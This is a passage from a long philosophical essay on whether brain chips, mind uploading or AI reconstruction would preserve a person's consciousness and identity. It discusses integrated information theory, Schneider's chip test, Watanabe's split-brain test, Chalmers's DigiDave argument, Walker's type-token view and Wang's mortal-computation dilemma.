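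A person with a partly artificial brain has a stronger case for being conscious than the robot, because she still has a living body. If consciousness requires only that a brain regulate a living body, chips could support it, since they could keep track of her heartbeat and blood sugar as her neurons did. But they could not if the tissue that produces experience must itself be alive, as Seth's emphasis on self-regeneration suggests. Even then, the new parts could be made from living neurons grown in a laboratory. Schneider, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* (November 2025), thinks that some existing systems made from cultured neurons already have at least a basic level of consciousness.

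Schwitzgebel has another reason to doubt that consciousness needs neurons just like ours. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be surprising if Earth were the only place with conscious beings, or if all the others shared the fine details of our biology. This supports the view that consciousness can arise in somewhat different materials, but it leaves open whether silicon is one of them, since every conscious being might still be a living organism.

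### The right program on the wrong hardware

Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a system's influence on itself, which it measures with a quantity called Φ (phi). On this theory, that influence is a property of the physical hardware, not of the program running on it. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing."

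Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, paired small systems of on–off units with basic stored-program computers that simulated them exactly. According to integrated information theory, each system and its computer would have different experiences even though they did the same thing, whatever the system was doing. They conclude that a computer could reproduce our behavior, and possibly the activity of our neurons, without having our experience.

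Engineers build computers from separate modules that pass finished results to one another. As Schwitzgebel explains, this theory therefore implies that a computer has many small subsystems, each with limited consciousness at most, and no humanlike mind across the whole machine. Shiller (2026) describes a related difference in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*. Particular circuits in a brain keep doing particular jobs for one mind, while an ordinary computer uses the same circuits for many different jobs.

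But the theory does not require biology. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense we are. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even inactive parts count, because an inactive neuron still belongs to the structure of possible causes and effects.

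So the location of Merge's machinery matters. Suppose one clinic replaces each neuron with a chip that has the same physical connections, and another transmits the neuron's work by radio to a computer in the cloud. The two customers might behave identically, but on integrated information theory, the first could remain conscious while the second would eventually lose most or all of her experience. Chalmers would expect both to stay conscious. He thinks simulating a conscious brain would produce consciousness, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

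If integrated information theory is true, the second customer, like Joe, could be deeply wrong about herself. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses the replacement argument against the theory for this reason. The theory's defenders have to accept this implication, and whether that is reasonable depends on how strong the other evidence for the theory is. In its favor, when researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic coil, its electrical response is generally more complex during waking and dreaming than during coma. However, nobody can calculate Φ for most systems, and the theory implies that a large but simple grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a person. A customer who could not decide between Chalmers's view and integrated information theory should still prefer the wired chips, since both allow that these could keep her conscious.

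### Where the debate stands

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that asked specialists how likely it is that computer systems could, in principle, have experiences. The median of the 66 answers was 90%, and gradual replacement was among the reasons respondents gave. Experts agree much less about actual machines. In November 2026, Hoel noted that one method of combining many theories gives estimates from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

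In a March 2026 survey, Schwitzgebel rejects both the replacement argument and the argument from autopoiesis, and concludes that we do not know whether AI systems will soon be conscious. Schneider thinks that consciousness in a nonbiological system depends on physical details, including patterns of matter and energy that involve quantum coherence, an effect in which the parts of a system behave as coordinated waves. If she is right, two systems with the same functional organization could differ in whether they feel anything. She states this view in her essay without defending it.

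The replacement argument nevertheless remains popular. In November 2026, NDTV reported a version by the Oxford philosopher Stephen Law, in which tiny devices replace all your neurons over a year. Law compares this to replacing a car's carburetor. The new part's material does not matter as long as it takes in fuel and air and delivers them to the engine. The comparison works for carburetors because we know what they are for, but we do not know whether neurons contribute to experience only through the signals they exchange. A critic can therefore accept Law's point about carburetors and still hold that something else about neurons matters too.

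### Why chatbots are a poor guide

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he does not think current AI systems are conscious, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that nobody knows, according to NDTV. But an answer about chatbots would be of little use to Merge's customers unless it rested on something that chatbots and brain chips have in common.

Schneider argues that chatbots claim to have feelings because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about mimicry. If designers train a system to produce humanlike text, that text is poor evidence of an inner life, although this does not show that the system has none. A functional duplicate of your brain would instead talk about pain because it had the same internal organization that leads you to do so, whether or not it had read anything on the subject. Mimicry would become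 a concern only if Merge replaced large parts of the brain with an AI trained to imitate the customer.

Chatbots are also organized differently from brains. Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that language models are not conscious because they do not keep learning as they are used. Even if this is correct, it is not evidence that a duplicate of your brain would lack consciousness, because the duplicate would have to keep learning as your brain does.

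Arguments against chatbot consciousness that rest on hardware or biology also apply to uploads and brain chips. If ordinary computers cannot be conscious because their circuits lack the right causal structure, neither a chatbot nor an upload running on them can be. If only living things can be conscious, silicon chips cannot support consciousness in a chatbot or in a brain. Conversely, if researchers established that a chatbot running on ordinary hardware was conscious, biological naturalism would be false, and integrated information theory would be wrong about such computers. The customer would then know that silicon can support experience, but she would still have to find out whether the chips in her own head did.

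## Could anyone tell whether consciousness had survived?

A Merge customer who wanted to know whether the chips supported experience could wait for scientists to agree on a theory of consciousness, but that may take a very long time. She could instead have one chip put in and see whether any of her experience went missing. Susan Schneider has proposed a test along these lines. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a more ambitious one, in which a person sees with a brain that is half machine.

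### Trying out a chip

In the chip test that Schneider (2016) describes on Schwitzgebel's blog, you stay awake while surgeons use a chip to replace a part of your brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness. If part of your visual field disappears, you will probably notice and tell them. Turner and Schneider call this a "substitution failure," and add that researchers could look for it in your behavior as well as your reports. The test could also run in reverse, with a patient who has lost some form of experience to an injury saying whether a chip has restored it.

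Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe a gentler version, in which doctors temporarily suppress the tissue, rather than removing it, while the chip takes over its work. They also point out that each chip would have to be smaller than any region that a serious theory treats as the basis of consciousness. Otherwise the patient might lose all experience at once and be unable to notice the loss.

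Schneider thinks a chip that passed the test would show that chips of its kind can support experience in the right surroundings. It would not show that a computer built from such chips was conscious, because the computer might be organized in the wrong way. This matters less to Merge's customers, whose brains are already organized in the right way. But a chip that passed in the visual cortex might still fail in the regions that produce pain or thirst, so customers would need to test the chips for every region that mattered.

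A single failure would show very little, since the surgeons might have connected a suitable chip badly. Schneider would blame the material only if engineers tried for years and never succeeded. Even then, as one reader commented on her post, the material might be capable of experience. If surgeons replaced your visual tissue with tissue from a friend's brain, for example, you might report going blind. That tissue can plainly support consciousness, but any experience it had would not be part of yours.

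### The same report either way

The chip test relies on the patient's report, and a good enough chip would leave that report unchanged. Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with a deliberately simplified picture of introspection. Imagine that your brain has a module that examines your own mind by sending queries to other regions and reading their answers. One of these, region B, normally produces your feeling of thirst. Doctors suppress region B and use a chip to receive its inputs and send the outputs it would have sent. When the module queries region B, the chip returns the usual answer, and you conclude that you still feel thirsty, whether or not you do. Real introspection is surely messier, but the same problem arises as long as it depends on signals that a chip can copy.

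Suppose that before the operation you think there is a 50% chance that the chip will work and preserve your experience, a 20% chance that it will work without preserving it, and a 30% chance that it will work badly enough for you to notice. If you notice nothing, you can rule out the last possibility. The chance that your experience is intact then rises from 50% to about 71%, and the chance that it is gone rises from 20% to about 29%. You have learned that the chip works, but the odds that a working chip has preserved your experience are still five to two.

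A report of loss is also hard to interpret. The patient can complain only if the signals reaching the rest of her brain have changed, which means the chip has not fully done the tissue's job. If engineers corrected the signals, her complaints would stop whether or not the experience had come back. If they never could, they would have good reason to give up on such chips, but they would not know whether the chips lacked experience as well as function. Someone who thinks that experience affects the brain in ways no chip could imitate can trust the test more, because on that view losing experience would itself disturb the signals and the patient would notice.

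Schneider expects real chips to differ from the tissue they replace, so she does not assume that they will copy its function exactly. She also considers a "sham qualia chip," built to convince its owner that she has experiences she lacks. She argues that fooling someone about her whole visual experience would take a great deal of extra engineering, and that we would hopefully know if anyone had done it. She proposes, not very seriously, a global ban on such chips. Schwitzgebel answered that a sham chip might be no harder to make than a genuine one. His later paper with Udell sets deliberate shams aside, because honest engineers trying only to match the tissue's signals could produce the same false reports of experience by accident. Schneider's earlier reply does not cover that case.

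Udell and Schwitzgebel also question whom the test could convince. Schneider proposed it because we should not simply believe a person whose whole brain is silicon when she says she is conscious. But then it is unclear why we should believe her when half or three-quarters of her brain is silicon. Anyone who distrusts such reports has little reason to accept the test's results, and anyone who already trusts them doesn't need the test. Claiming that genuine introspection is never wrong does not help, since a skeptic can then doubt whether she is introspecting at all.

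Schneider could reply that we have no reason to doubt the patient's judgment after one small operation, because nearly all of her brain is still alive. But someone with good judgment can still be wrong if her evidence is false. Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) compares a patient like this to someone with excellent eyesight who looks at a red tree through a device that turns red light green. He will say the tree is green, even though nothing is wrong with his eyes.

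Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the test could be useful to people with narrower worries, such as theorists who care about how a system works internally, including supporters of integrated information theory. Replacing a brain in stages might reveal that the new parts work very differently inside, for example by passing signals only forward. Copying the whole brain at once would hide this difference.

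Schneider devised another test with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner (a different Turner from her coauthor on merging with AI). Developers would keep an AI away from the internet and from human writing about consciousness, then ask it about things like swapping bodies or surviving the deletion of its program. If it readily understood, the best explanation might be that it was drawing on experiences of its own. Udell and Schwitzgebel raise the same objection about this test's audience. The test also can't be used on a merged being or an upload, because its memory would include a lifetime of the original person's conversations about feelings, dreams and death.

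### Being wrong about your own sight

Anosognosia is a patient's unawareness of her own disability. Some people who cannot move their left arm after a stroke deny that anything is wrong with it, and people with Anton syndrome deny that they are blind. These patients have the impaired reasoning that Chalmers pointed to, but they also differ from someone with a perfect chip because doctors can discover their mistake. Someone with Anton syndrome says she can see, then walks into a chair or gives the wrong number when the doctor holds up three fingers. If a perfect chip had made her experience disappear, she would still walk around the chair and answer "three."

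Blindsight seems more encouraging for Schneider. These patients know that they have lost conscious sight, although *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020) notes that they still react to what is in front of them. A patient with a chip that didn't support consciousness might notice a similar loss. However, the damaged tissue in blindsight has stopped sending its usual signals, which gives the rest of the brain evidence of the loss. A chip that restored those signals would remove that evidence.

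No injury can show what happens when the signals stay the same and only the material changes. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that science cannot settle whether any AI is conscious, because an objective description never captures everything we can say from the first-person point of view. Watanabe agrees that outside observation will not settle the question, but his laboratory at the University of Tokyo proposes connecting a machine to a human brain so that the person can "see", from the first-person point of view, whether there is any consciousness in the machine.

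### Half a brain, half a machine

The idea comes from operations for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the cortex. According to Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, patients can come through this with their memory and personality unchanged. But careful experiments have revealed a division. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes one in which the patient stares at a point between two screens, and an image appears on one of them for a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to turn her eyes toward it. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field, so only one gets the picture. If it goes to the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak, she typically says she saw nothing, yet her left hand can pick out the matching object.

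Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for this research, concluded that split-brain patients have two independent streams of consciousness. Watanabe infers that each hemisphere can sustain its own stream and that the two streams join in an intact brain. If a machine hemisphere also had a stream, that stream might join a living hemisphere's in the same way.

To build the machine, researchers would use an electron microscope to map the wiring of a dead person's brain, then reproduce it in a simulated network of neurons that send pulses as real ones do. In Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, Watanabe suggests training the network on a lifetime's worth of video and giving it a virtual body if necessary. Researchers would then check that the network recognizes what it sees and that its activity is as noisy as that of a mammal's brain.

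Surgeons would next cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles that link the hemispheres, and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the severed fibers to grow onto the sheet, which would then read signals from them and send signals back. The machine would replace, say, the right hemisphere as the left hemisphere's partner, and would receive the left half of the scene. Without a partner, the left hemisphere should see little or nothing on that side, like the graphic designer who lost his right hemisphere to a stroke. Watanabe holds that if the person sees the whole scene, we must conclude that the machine has a stream of visual consciousness.

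Experiencing both sides of the scene wouldn't necessarily mean the machine was conscious. Like a cochlear implant, an unconscious machine might send the left hemisphere enough information for it to produce the whole experience by itself. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, argues that copying the natural connections between the hemispheres avoids this problem. That would be right if those connections carry too little detail for one hemisphere to construct the other's half of the scene. This gives his test an advantage over a simple implant, but the test depends on the connections being that limited and cannot check whether they are.

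The test also has the same main problem as the chip test. If the machine sends exactly the signals that a living right hemisphere would send, the left hemisphere will report a complete scene, whether or not there is any experience of the scene's left side. The speaking left hemisphere is also known to invent explanations. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017) describes a case in which the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and the right one a snowy scene. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel. The speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, and when asked about the choice, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

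The split-brain evidence is disputed. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017), a physics paper, cites researchers who think these patients have divided perception but undivided consciousness, perhaps because links below the cortex still join the two hemispheres. If so, the patients are poor evidence that each hemisphere has a separate stream of consciousness that could merge with a machine's. Those links might also let the person's own right hemisphere supply some of what she saw on the left, unless surgeons removed or silenced it. Split-brain patients can even pass information between their hemispheres unknowingly, through small cues such as head movements.

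*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) argues that you can study another mind from outside without changing, but that to know its consciousness at first hand you must join with it and become a somewhat different self. A person half made of machine might then be reporting the experience of a new, combined subject. She would also be the only one with direct evidence, so everyone who had not had the operation would have to rely on her word, although Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, writes of "seeing for ourselves."

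Watanabe's work remains theoretical. He told Research Features that the hardware might be ready in a decade or so, and that the greater challenge would be to make the simulated network behave like a brain. He also hopes to turn the test into a way of uploading people, in which a person's memories would gradually pass into the machine and consciousness would continue without a break when the living hemispheres died. But the test is worth trying because it includes a living hemisphere, whose reports we already have reason to trust. After that hemisphere died, only the machine's reports would be left, and Schneider's reluctance to trust the silicon person's reports would apply to them too.

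### Can a test show who you are?

Turner and Schneider think consciousness is easier to investigate than identity. Schneider suspects that the chip test, or something like it, could show whether a new material supports consciousness. Both find it hard to imagine any test of theories of identity, because a person's conscious upload or molecular duplicate would behave just as she did, have her memories, and sincerely say it was her.

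If identical behavior makes it impossible to test whether a duplicate is the same person, it also makes it impossible to test whether the duplicate is conscious. A duplicate with no experience would behave just as the original did, and would say that it had feelings. Behavior may reveal chips that work imperfectly, but it may also reveal imperfect copies, for instance if they get a childhood memory wrong.

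Investigators can also learn much about a merged being's history. Someone who watched the operation would know whether the original brain was still working, whether the body had stayed alive, and whether the patient had been awake throughout. An upload that remembered walking into the clinic could read the records and learn that technicians had switched it on that afternoon. But the records would not show which of these facts matter for survival. Similarly, scientists could measure everything a chip does and still not know whether that activity is enough for experience.

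From the first-person point of view, a being can be surer that it is conscious than that it is the same person as before. Unless illusionists are right, a being in severe pain cannot be wrong in thinking that it feels something, but a conscious copy that remembers its wedding might falsely believe that it was there. Staying awake during the procedure would not settle whether the customer was the same person. She might remember an unbroken stream of consciousness from the first chip to the last, but so would a copy of her made at the end.

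If survival requires consciousness, a reliable test showing that the customer's experience had ended for good would also show that she had not survived, but a test showing that the new being was conscious would leave open who it was. In her interview with Horgan, Schneider discussed Nathan, a character in the television comedy *Upload* whose mind goes into a computer after an accident. She said the being in the computer might or might not be conscious, but "it wouldn't be him in any case."

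## Could a conscious successor be someone else?

A molecule-for-molecule twin could have the same kinds of experience as you without being you. Chalmers concludes from this case that personal identity, unlike consciousness, does not depend on organization alone. Proving that an upload is conscious therefore does not prove that it is the original person.

The twin shows that having the same sort of conscious states as you is not enough to make someone you, but perhaps nobody thinks it is. On most psychological theories, a later person is you only if she has her memories *because* you had yours. An upload made from a scan of your brain would meet this condition, but a twin who happened to match you would not, since nothing in your brain caused the contents of his. Defenders of uploading can therefore agree with Chalmers about the twin and still expect to survive uploading.

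### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers also considers an upload that leaves the original person alive. Yesterday, technicians scanned a man called Dave without harming him, and a computer now runs an emulation of his brain. If the emulation is conscious, there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has Dave's brain and body, and DigiDave, who is in the computer. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it is natural to think that only BioDave has a right to Dave's house, because BioDave is Dave. Chalmers builds an argument against destructive uploading on this judgment:

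1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan leaves the brain intact, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So if the scan destroys Dave's brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

Premise 2 is plausible because DigiDave has the same experiences and memories in both cases, and the memories came from Dave by the same route. Destroying a brain in the next room changes nothing in the computer, so it is hard to see how it could make DigiDave the same person as Dave.

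Closest-continuer theorists reject premise 2. They think you are whichever later being continues you most closely, as long as the link is close enough. While both exist, BioDave is a closer continuer than DigiDave, but if the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer and is Dave. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Suppose the technician forgets to destroy the brain. DigiDave wakes up believing that he is Dave, and he is wrong, but he would have been right if she had destroyed it. If she destroys it an hour later, he still cannot become Dave, because nobody can start out as one person and later be numerically identical to another.

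Ties are also a problem for the closest-continuer theory. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, points out that if a scan destroyed the original and produced several equally good replicas, we could pick out the real one only by something like a lottery. A closest-continuer theorist can say that none of them is Dave, but then Dave would die if the scan produced two good replicas, though he would have survived if it had produced only one. Some facts about a person do depend on what happens elsewhere, as when a woman becomes a widow because her husband dies on the other side of the world. But widowhood is a relation to her husband, and it is harder to believe that whether someone still exists could depend on events elsewhere.

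Someone could instead reject premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so both would be Dave, and since identity is transitive, BioDave would be DigiDave. They cannot be the same person if BioDave has a headache and DigiDave does not. The philosopher David Lewis avoided this contradiction in similar cases by proposing that there were two people all along, who shared one body until they separated. But then the number of people in Dave's body last year depends on whether anyone scanned him yesterday.

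Chalmers thinks the best reply for defenders of uploading is to treat the scan as fission, the division of one person into two equally good continuers. In the standard imaginary example, surgeons put the two hemispheres of a brain into different bodies, where both keep working well. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people but is related to both by what he called R, which consists of psychological continuity and connectedness. He thought that R, not identity, is what matters. Chalmers suggests that we might call this relation "survival," in a looser sense than usual, since Dave can survive as BioDave and as DigiDave without being either of them.

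If Dave survives equally as both, it is no longer clear why only BioDave should keep the house. *Fission, sameness, and survival* raises another difficulty by arguing that relation R also holds *between* the branches. BioDave and DigiDave share nearly all their memories and character traits, so BioDave would seem to survive as DigiDave, even though neither developed from the other.

Chalmers leans toward thinking he would survive a destructive scan, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo one. The 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, and 38% accepted or leaned toward calling this survival and 31% death. Supporters of psychological theories favored survival by 67% to 22%, and supporters of biological theories favored death by 70% to 12%.

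### The man left in the scanner

Schneider presents a similar case as an objection to patternism in the book excerpt in Nautilus, where she retells part of Robert Sawyer's science-fiction novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, the hero, has a brain tumor that could kill him at any moment. A company called Immortex offers to copy the configuration of his brain into an android, which will take over his possessions and legal identity. The human Jake will live out his remaining time in a comfortable colony on the moon. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life. Then the doctor tells him he can come out, and he realizes he is still in his dying body.

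Schneider calls this the reduplication problem. The man and the android have the same pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake Sullivan, but only one person can be him. Later in the novel there are many copies, and each believes it is the original. Schneider concludes that having your pattern is not sufficient for being you, although it might be necessary.

Schneider suggests that the missing condition is a continuous path through space and time. When you go out to get the mail, you pass through the places in between. Jake walks into the laboratory, walks out again and boards a spaceship to the moon. If the android were Jake, he would have followed one path for 42 years and then jumped instantly to another. Schneider therefore considers the man on the moon the real Jake and the android an impostor who does not know he is one. A patternist who adds this condition has to accept that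 uploading is not a way to survive and that Immortex is selling its customers replacements.

This condition gives the answer about Jake that most readers probably expect, but it does not solve the general problem. If surgeons moved his two hemispheres into different bodies, each hemisphere would have followed a continuous path from his skull, and Schneider would still need to say which resulting person, if either, was Jake.

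Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, objects to the usual description of such cases, in which *you* stay in your old body while a copy wakes up somewhere else, because it assumes which one is you. Both the man and the android remember lying in the scanner and hoping to wake up cured, and from the android's point of view the hope has come true. Wiley adds that feeling you are still in the same place proves little. A child who falls asleep in the car and wakes up in bed is the same child, and a virtual-reality headset can make people feel they have a different body without replacing them.

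Wiley is right that the man's disappointment does not settle the matter. But the man has the brain Jake had before the scan, which kept working the whole time, while technicians had only just put the android's together. On Duncan's version of the consciousness-based theory, this is decisive, because the man has the parts that produced Jake's consciousness and the android does not. Wiley compares the scan to cell division, in which neither of the two new cells is the original. That comparison fits the separated hemispheres better than it fits a scan that leaves one brain untouched and builds another from new material.

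### Can one stream become two?

Wiley defends a theory that Michael Cerullo calls branching identity. On this theory, Jake's consciousness forks in the scanner and continues in both the man and the android. Its supporters give up numerical identity, so they don't have to claim that one being is identical to two. They hold that consciousness is what continues, and they see no reason why one stream should not lead into two. They cite split-brain patients as a real example, although researchers dispute whether these patients have two streams. Because people can survive losing a hemisphere, supporters also propose that your consciousness continues in any being that starts out with at least half of your psychological structure.

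Surprisingly, the theory implies that a scan meant to extend your life should destroy your brain. If it does so before the two beings have different experiences, only one branch remains, and your consciousness continues in it. Otherwise, one branch will still age and die. By this reasoning, Immortex was wrong to let Jake climb out of the scanner.

One argument for branching identity resembles Chalmers's case of the switch between neurons and chips. In it, control switches between your neurons and machines every 30 milliseconds, too fast for you to experience the changes as separate moments. If only your living brain could carry your consciousness, a new subject might have to begin in the middle of an experience, such as halfway through understanding a sentence. Nobody would notice, including the new subject. Supporters find this as absurd as Joe, the man who sees faded pink and insists that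 it is bright red. But Joe is hard to believe in because he is wrong about how things feel to him *now*. The new subject would be wrong only about whether it had existed a moment earlier, and a conscious copy can easily be wrong about its past.

In another argument, supporters treat every total experience, including the feeling of having existed for some time, as a point in a space of possible experiences, and hold that two beings at the same point share one identity. Chalmers and his twin would then share one identity if their total experiences matched for even a moment. But if someone shot Chalmers at that moment, he would die and his twin would not.

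### People and copies of *Hamlet*

Walker thinks the question "Is it the same person?" is ambiguous. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who observed that a page may contain about twenty *the*'s although English has only one word "the." Each printed *the* is a token, and the word they share is the type. Similarly, Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives, and two people with different copies can read the same play. If a machine scanned Walker, destroyed his body and made a thousand replicas, the original token would be gone, but the type would continue in all the replicas. Critics who say that only one of the replicas could be Walker assume that personal identity means token identity.

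Walker supports his view with a story about the Vorlons, an advanced alien species from the television series *Babylon 5*. They warn you that within twelve hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and damage your intelligence. They cannot prevent it, but they can make an exact replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one of the two bodies may live. Most people Walker has asked would choose the replica, but most of his students and friends would refuse to use a teletransporter just to save three weeks of travel to Mars. His theory explains both answers. You lose the token in both cases, but only the replica saves enough of the type from damage to justify the loss.

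But choosing the replica does not show that the replica is you. One reader, replying to the forum post *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker*, says we could care about some things more than numerical identity. The reader also answers a second Vorlon story, in which people learn that aliens have been secretly replacing everyone's body each night. Walker thinks hardly anyone would conclude that she was born today and had no children. The reader compares this to gold. If we learned that the atomic number of our gold jewelry had been changing for years, we would conclude that atomic number had never been what made it gold. But this does not show that atomic number is unimportant to gold in the real world. Likewise, if bodies were replaced every night, "the same person" would never have meant "the same body," but we do not live in that world.

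Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees with Walker that uploading is possible only if people are something like books. A fax machine sends only information, which another machine uses to mark a different sheet of paper, while the original sheet stays where it was. Uploading a file works the same way, so technicians can upload you only if you are the information in your brain and not the brain that stores it.

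A novelist can be satisfied if any copy of her book survives, but a painter whose original has burned will not be satisfied with a photograph of it. Goldwater's explanation is that a book is abstract and can exist in many copies at once, while a painting is one particular object, so any duplicate is a copy or a forgery. An upload is at best a good reproduction of you if you are like a painting, but if you are like a book, many equally genuine instances of you could exist at once.

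Goldwater argues that the leading theories of personal identity all treat people as particular objects, whether animals, souls, or beings identified by their memories. Even Locke's theory does this, though it seems friendly to uploading. Locke imagined the soul of a prince carrying his memories into a cobbler's body. This is like mailing a letter, which moves the paper itself, and being able to mail something doesn't show that it can be faxed. So although the psychological theory handles brain transplants well, it doesn't follow that a person would survive a scan.

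Goldwater does not claim to have shown that uploading is impossible, and he suggests replies its defenders could make to Olson's objection that patterns never change or do anything. On change, they could say that a composer can revise a symphony itself, not just a particular performance of it. On action, they could say that if you were an abstract object, "I run" could be a loose way of saying that the body you are in runs. Parfit thought it would be a mistake to love a type as we love a person, but Goldwater replies that people do love books and symphonies.

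Experience is harder to fit into Walker's view that a person is a type. Suppose two replicas of you wake up in separate rooms and someone burns one replica's hand. The other feels nothing, although both are tokens of the same type. If you are the type, it is unclear whether you are in pain. You could also know that a future being will be of your type without knowing whether you will feel what happens to it. Copies of *Hamlet* do not raise this problem, because they feel nothing. Walker agrees that the original token does not survive a destructive scan, so if survival requires numerical identity, his theory gives the same answer as Schneider's.

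### Wang's dilemma

Most of these arguments assume that the upload would be conscious. Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, thinks they overlook what consciousness requires. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026), Wang presents would-be uploaders with a dilemma: if the upload is not conscious, its continued existence is worth nothing, and if it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me."

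The dilemma depends on a distinction between two kinds of computation. An ordinary computer program is "immortal" because engineers can specify it separately from any machine, copy it exactly, and run it on new hardware when the old hardware fails. A "mortal" computation depends on the physical system that carries it out and ends when that system stops working. For example, a device might learn a task by adjusting to the quirks of its own components. Its settings would not work in a device with different quirks, so nobody could extract them as a general program.

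Wang thinks that consciousness is mortal computation, because the two have three features in common:

- **They need energy.** A mortal computation can continue only while energy flows through the system. The brain's energy use falls markedly in deep anesthesia and coma.
- **They are particular to one system.** Each brain's physical makeup and history have shaped it in ways that nobody can transfer. Likewise, an experience always belongs to a particular subject, who has it from the inside.
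- **They wear out.** The system's abilities decline irreversibly as its parts decay, as consciousness does in degenerative disease and death.

An upload that runs as an ordinary program would lack these features and so would not be conscious. Engineers might build an upload that had them, but it would have its own hardware and history, and therefore its own consciousness. Wang thinks gradual replacement would also produce another being, only more slowly.

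The brain constantly replaces its own matter, so one might object that by Wang's reasoning we would all keep dying. Wang replies that a living brain maintains and repairs itself as part of a self-regulating system, whereas engineers who replace its parts are rebuilding it from outside. The difference is real but one of degree. Surgeons also intervene from outside, and Wang accepts that identity breaks only after enough rebuilding, without saying how much is enough.

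The evidence that consciousness is mortal computation is also weak. A liver needs energy, has its own history and wears out, but nobody concludes that it is conscious. Consciousness might have these features only because all the conscious beings we know are alive. Functionalists would say that any system with the right organization is conscious, whether or not another machine could take over its work.

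Even without this premise, the first half of the dilemma has considerable support. Consciousness-based theorists accept it because, on their view, a permanently unconscious upload would not be you. Chalmers makes the milder claim that life without consciousness would have greatly diminished meaning and value. But an unconscious upload that behaved as you do might look after your family well, so "worth nothing" is too strong if you care about that.

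Wang needs a further claim about identity to get from "its consciousness belongs to it" to "its consciousness does not belong to me." Every experience belongs to some subject, but that does not identify the subject. DigiDave's pain is his own, and if he is Dave, it is also Dave's pain. Mortal computation provides the further claim by tying each consciousness to particular hardware.

Other claims also support the conclusion that a conscious upload made from a scan would be someone else. Chalmers's argument about DigiDave requires no view about hardware, only the judgments that Dave stays with his brain when both beings exist and that destroying the brain would not change who DigiDave is. Animalism and Duncan's requirement of shared parts lead to the same conclusion. A person could therefore believe that consciousness can run on any computer and still accept the second half of Wang's dilemma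 for scan-and-copy. A closest-continuer theorist can reject it, since on that theory a conscious upload with no surviving rival may be you. Gradual replacement never leaves a BioDave alongside the upload, so the argument about DigiDave does not directly apply to it.

### A successor made from records

Most people who want an artificial successor will not leave behind a detailed brain scan. The closest option for them would be what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, which he illustrates with a superintelligent AI that rebuilds Einstein from records. The AI might be able to infer a great deal from limited evidence because all human brains have much in common. If it made a functional duplicate of Einstein, an optimist would say that Einstein had survived, as if waking from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that the AI had at best made a copy of him.

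Chalmers thinks people should generally judge this case as they judge uploads made from scans. Every successor in the table is assumed to be conscious and accurate.

| View | Scan leaves your brain intact | Scan destroys your brain | An AI uses records after your death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else |
| Schneider's pattern plus a continuous path | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else |
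| Closest continuer | Someone else | You | Perhaps you |
| Fission | You survive as both, in Parfit's looser sense | You survive, at least in that sense | Perhaps you survive in that sense |
| Walker | Same type, different token | Same type, different token | Same type, different token |
| Wang | Someone else | Someone else | Someone else |

The "perhaps" entries depend on how the records came to shape the successor. Psychological theorists require the right sort of causal link, and learning beliefs from your mother does not count as one. A reconstructed Einstein would get his beliefs in a somewhat similar way, from Einstein's letters and people who had listened to him. A scan copies the brain's states, so someone could think that a person would survive scanning but not reconstruction from his letters.

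Wang also describes making a successor without copying a brain. Engineers would first build a conscious AI, then train it on your experiences, decisions and memories until it thought as you do. There is reason to think this successor would be someone else. If the AI was already conscious while you were alive, it was a different subject from you, and no training can make one subject numerically identical to another. Its makers could avoid this objection only by claiming that the training ended the original subject and brought you into existence in its place.

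Companies and researchers already make cruder successors by training or prompting AI systems to imitate particular people. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a way to evaluate such personality clones without deciding whether they are conscious. Brunet replaces the single question of whether a clone has someone's identity with three that researchers could measure:

- **Does it behave like this particular person?** Answering this requires information about the original, and ideally a judge who knew them.
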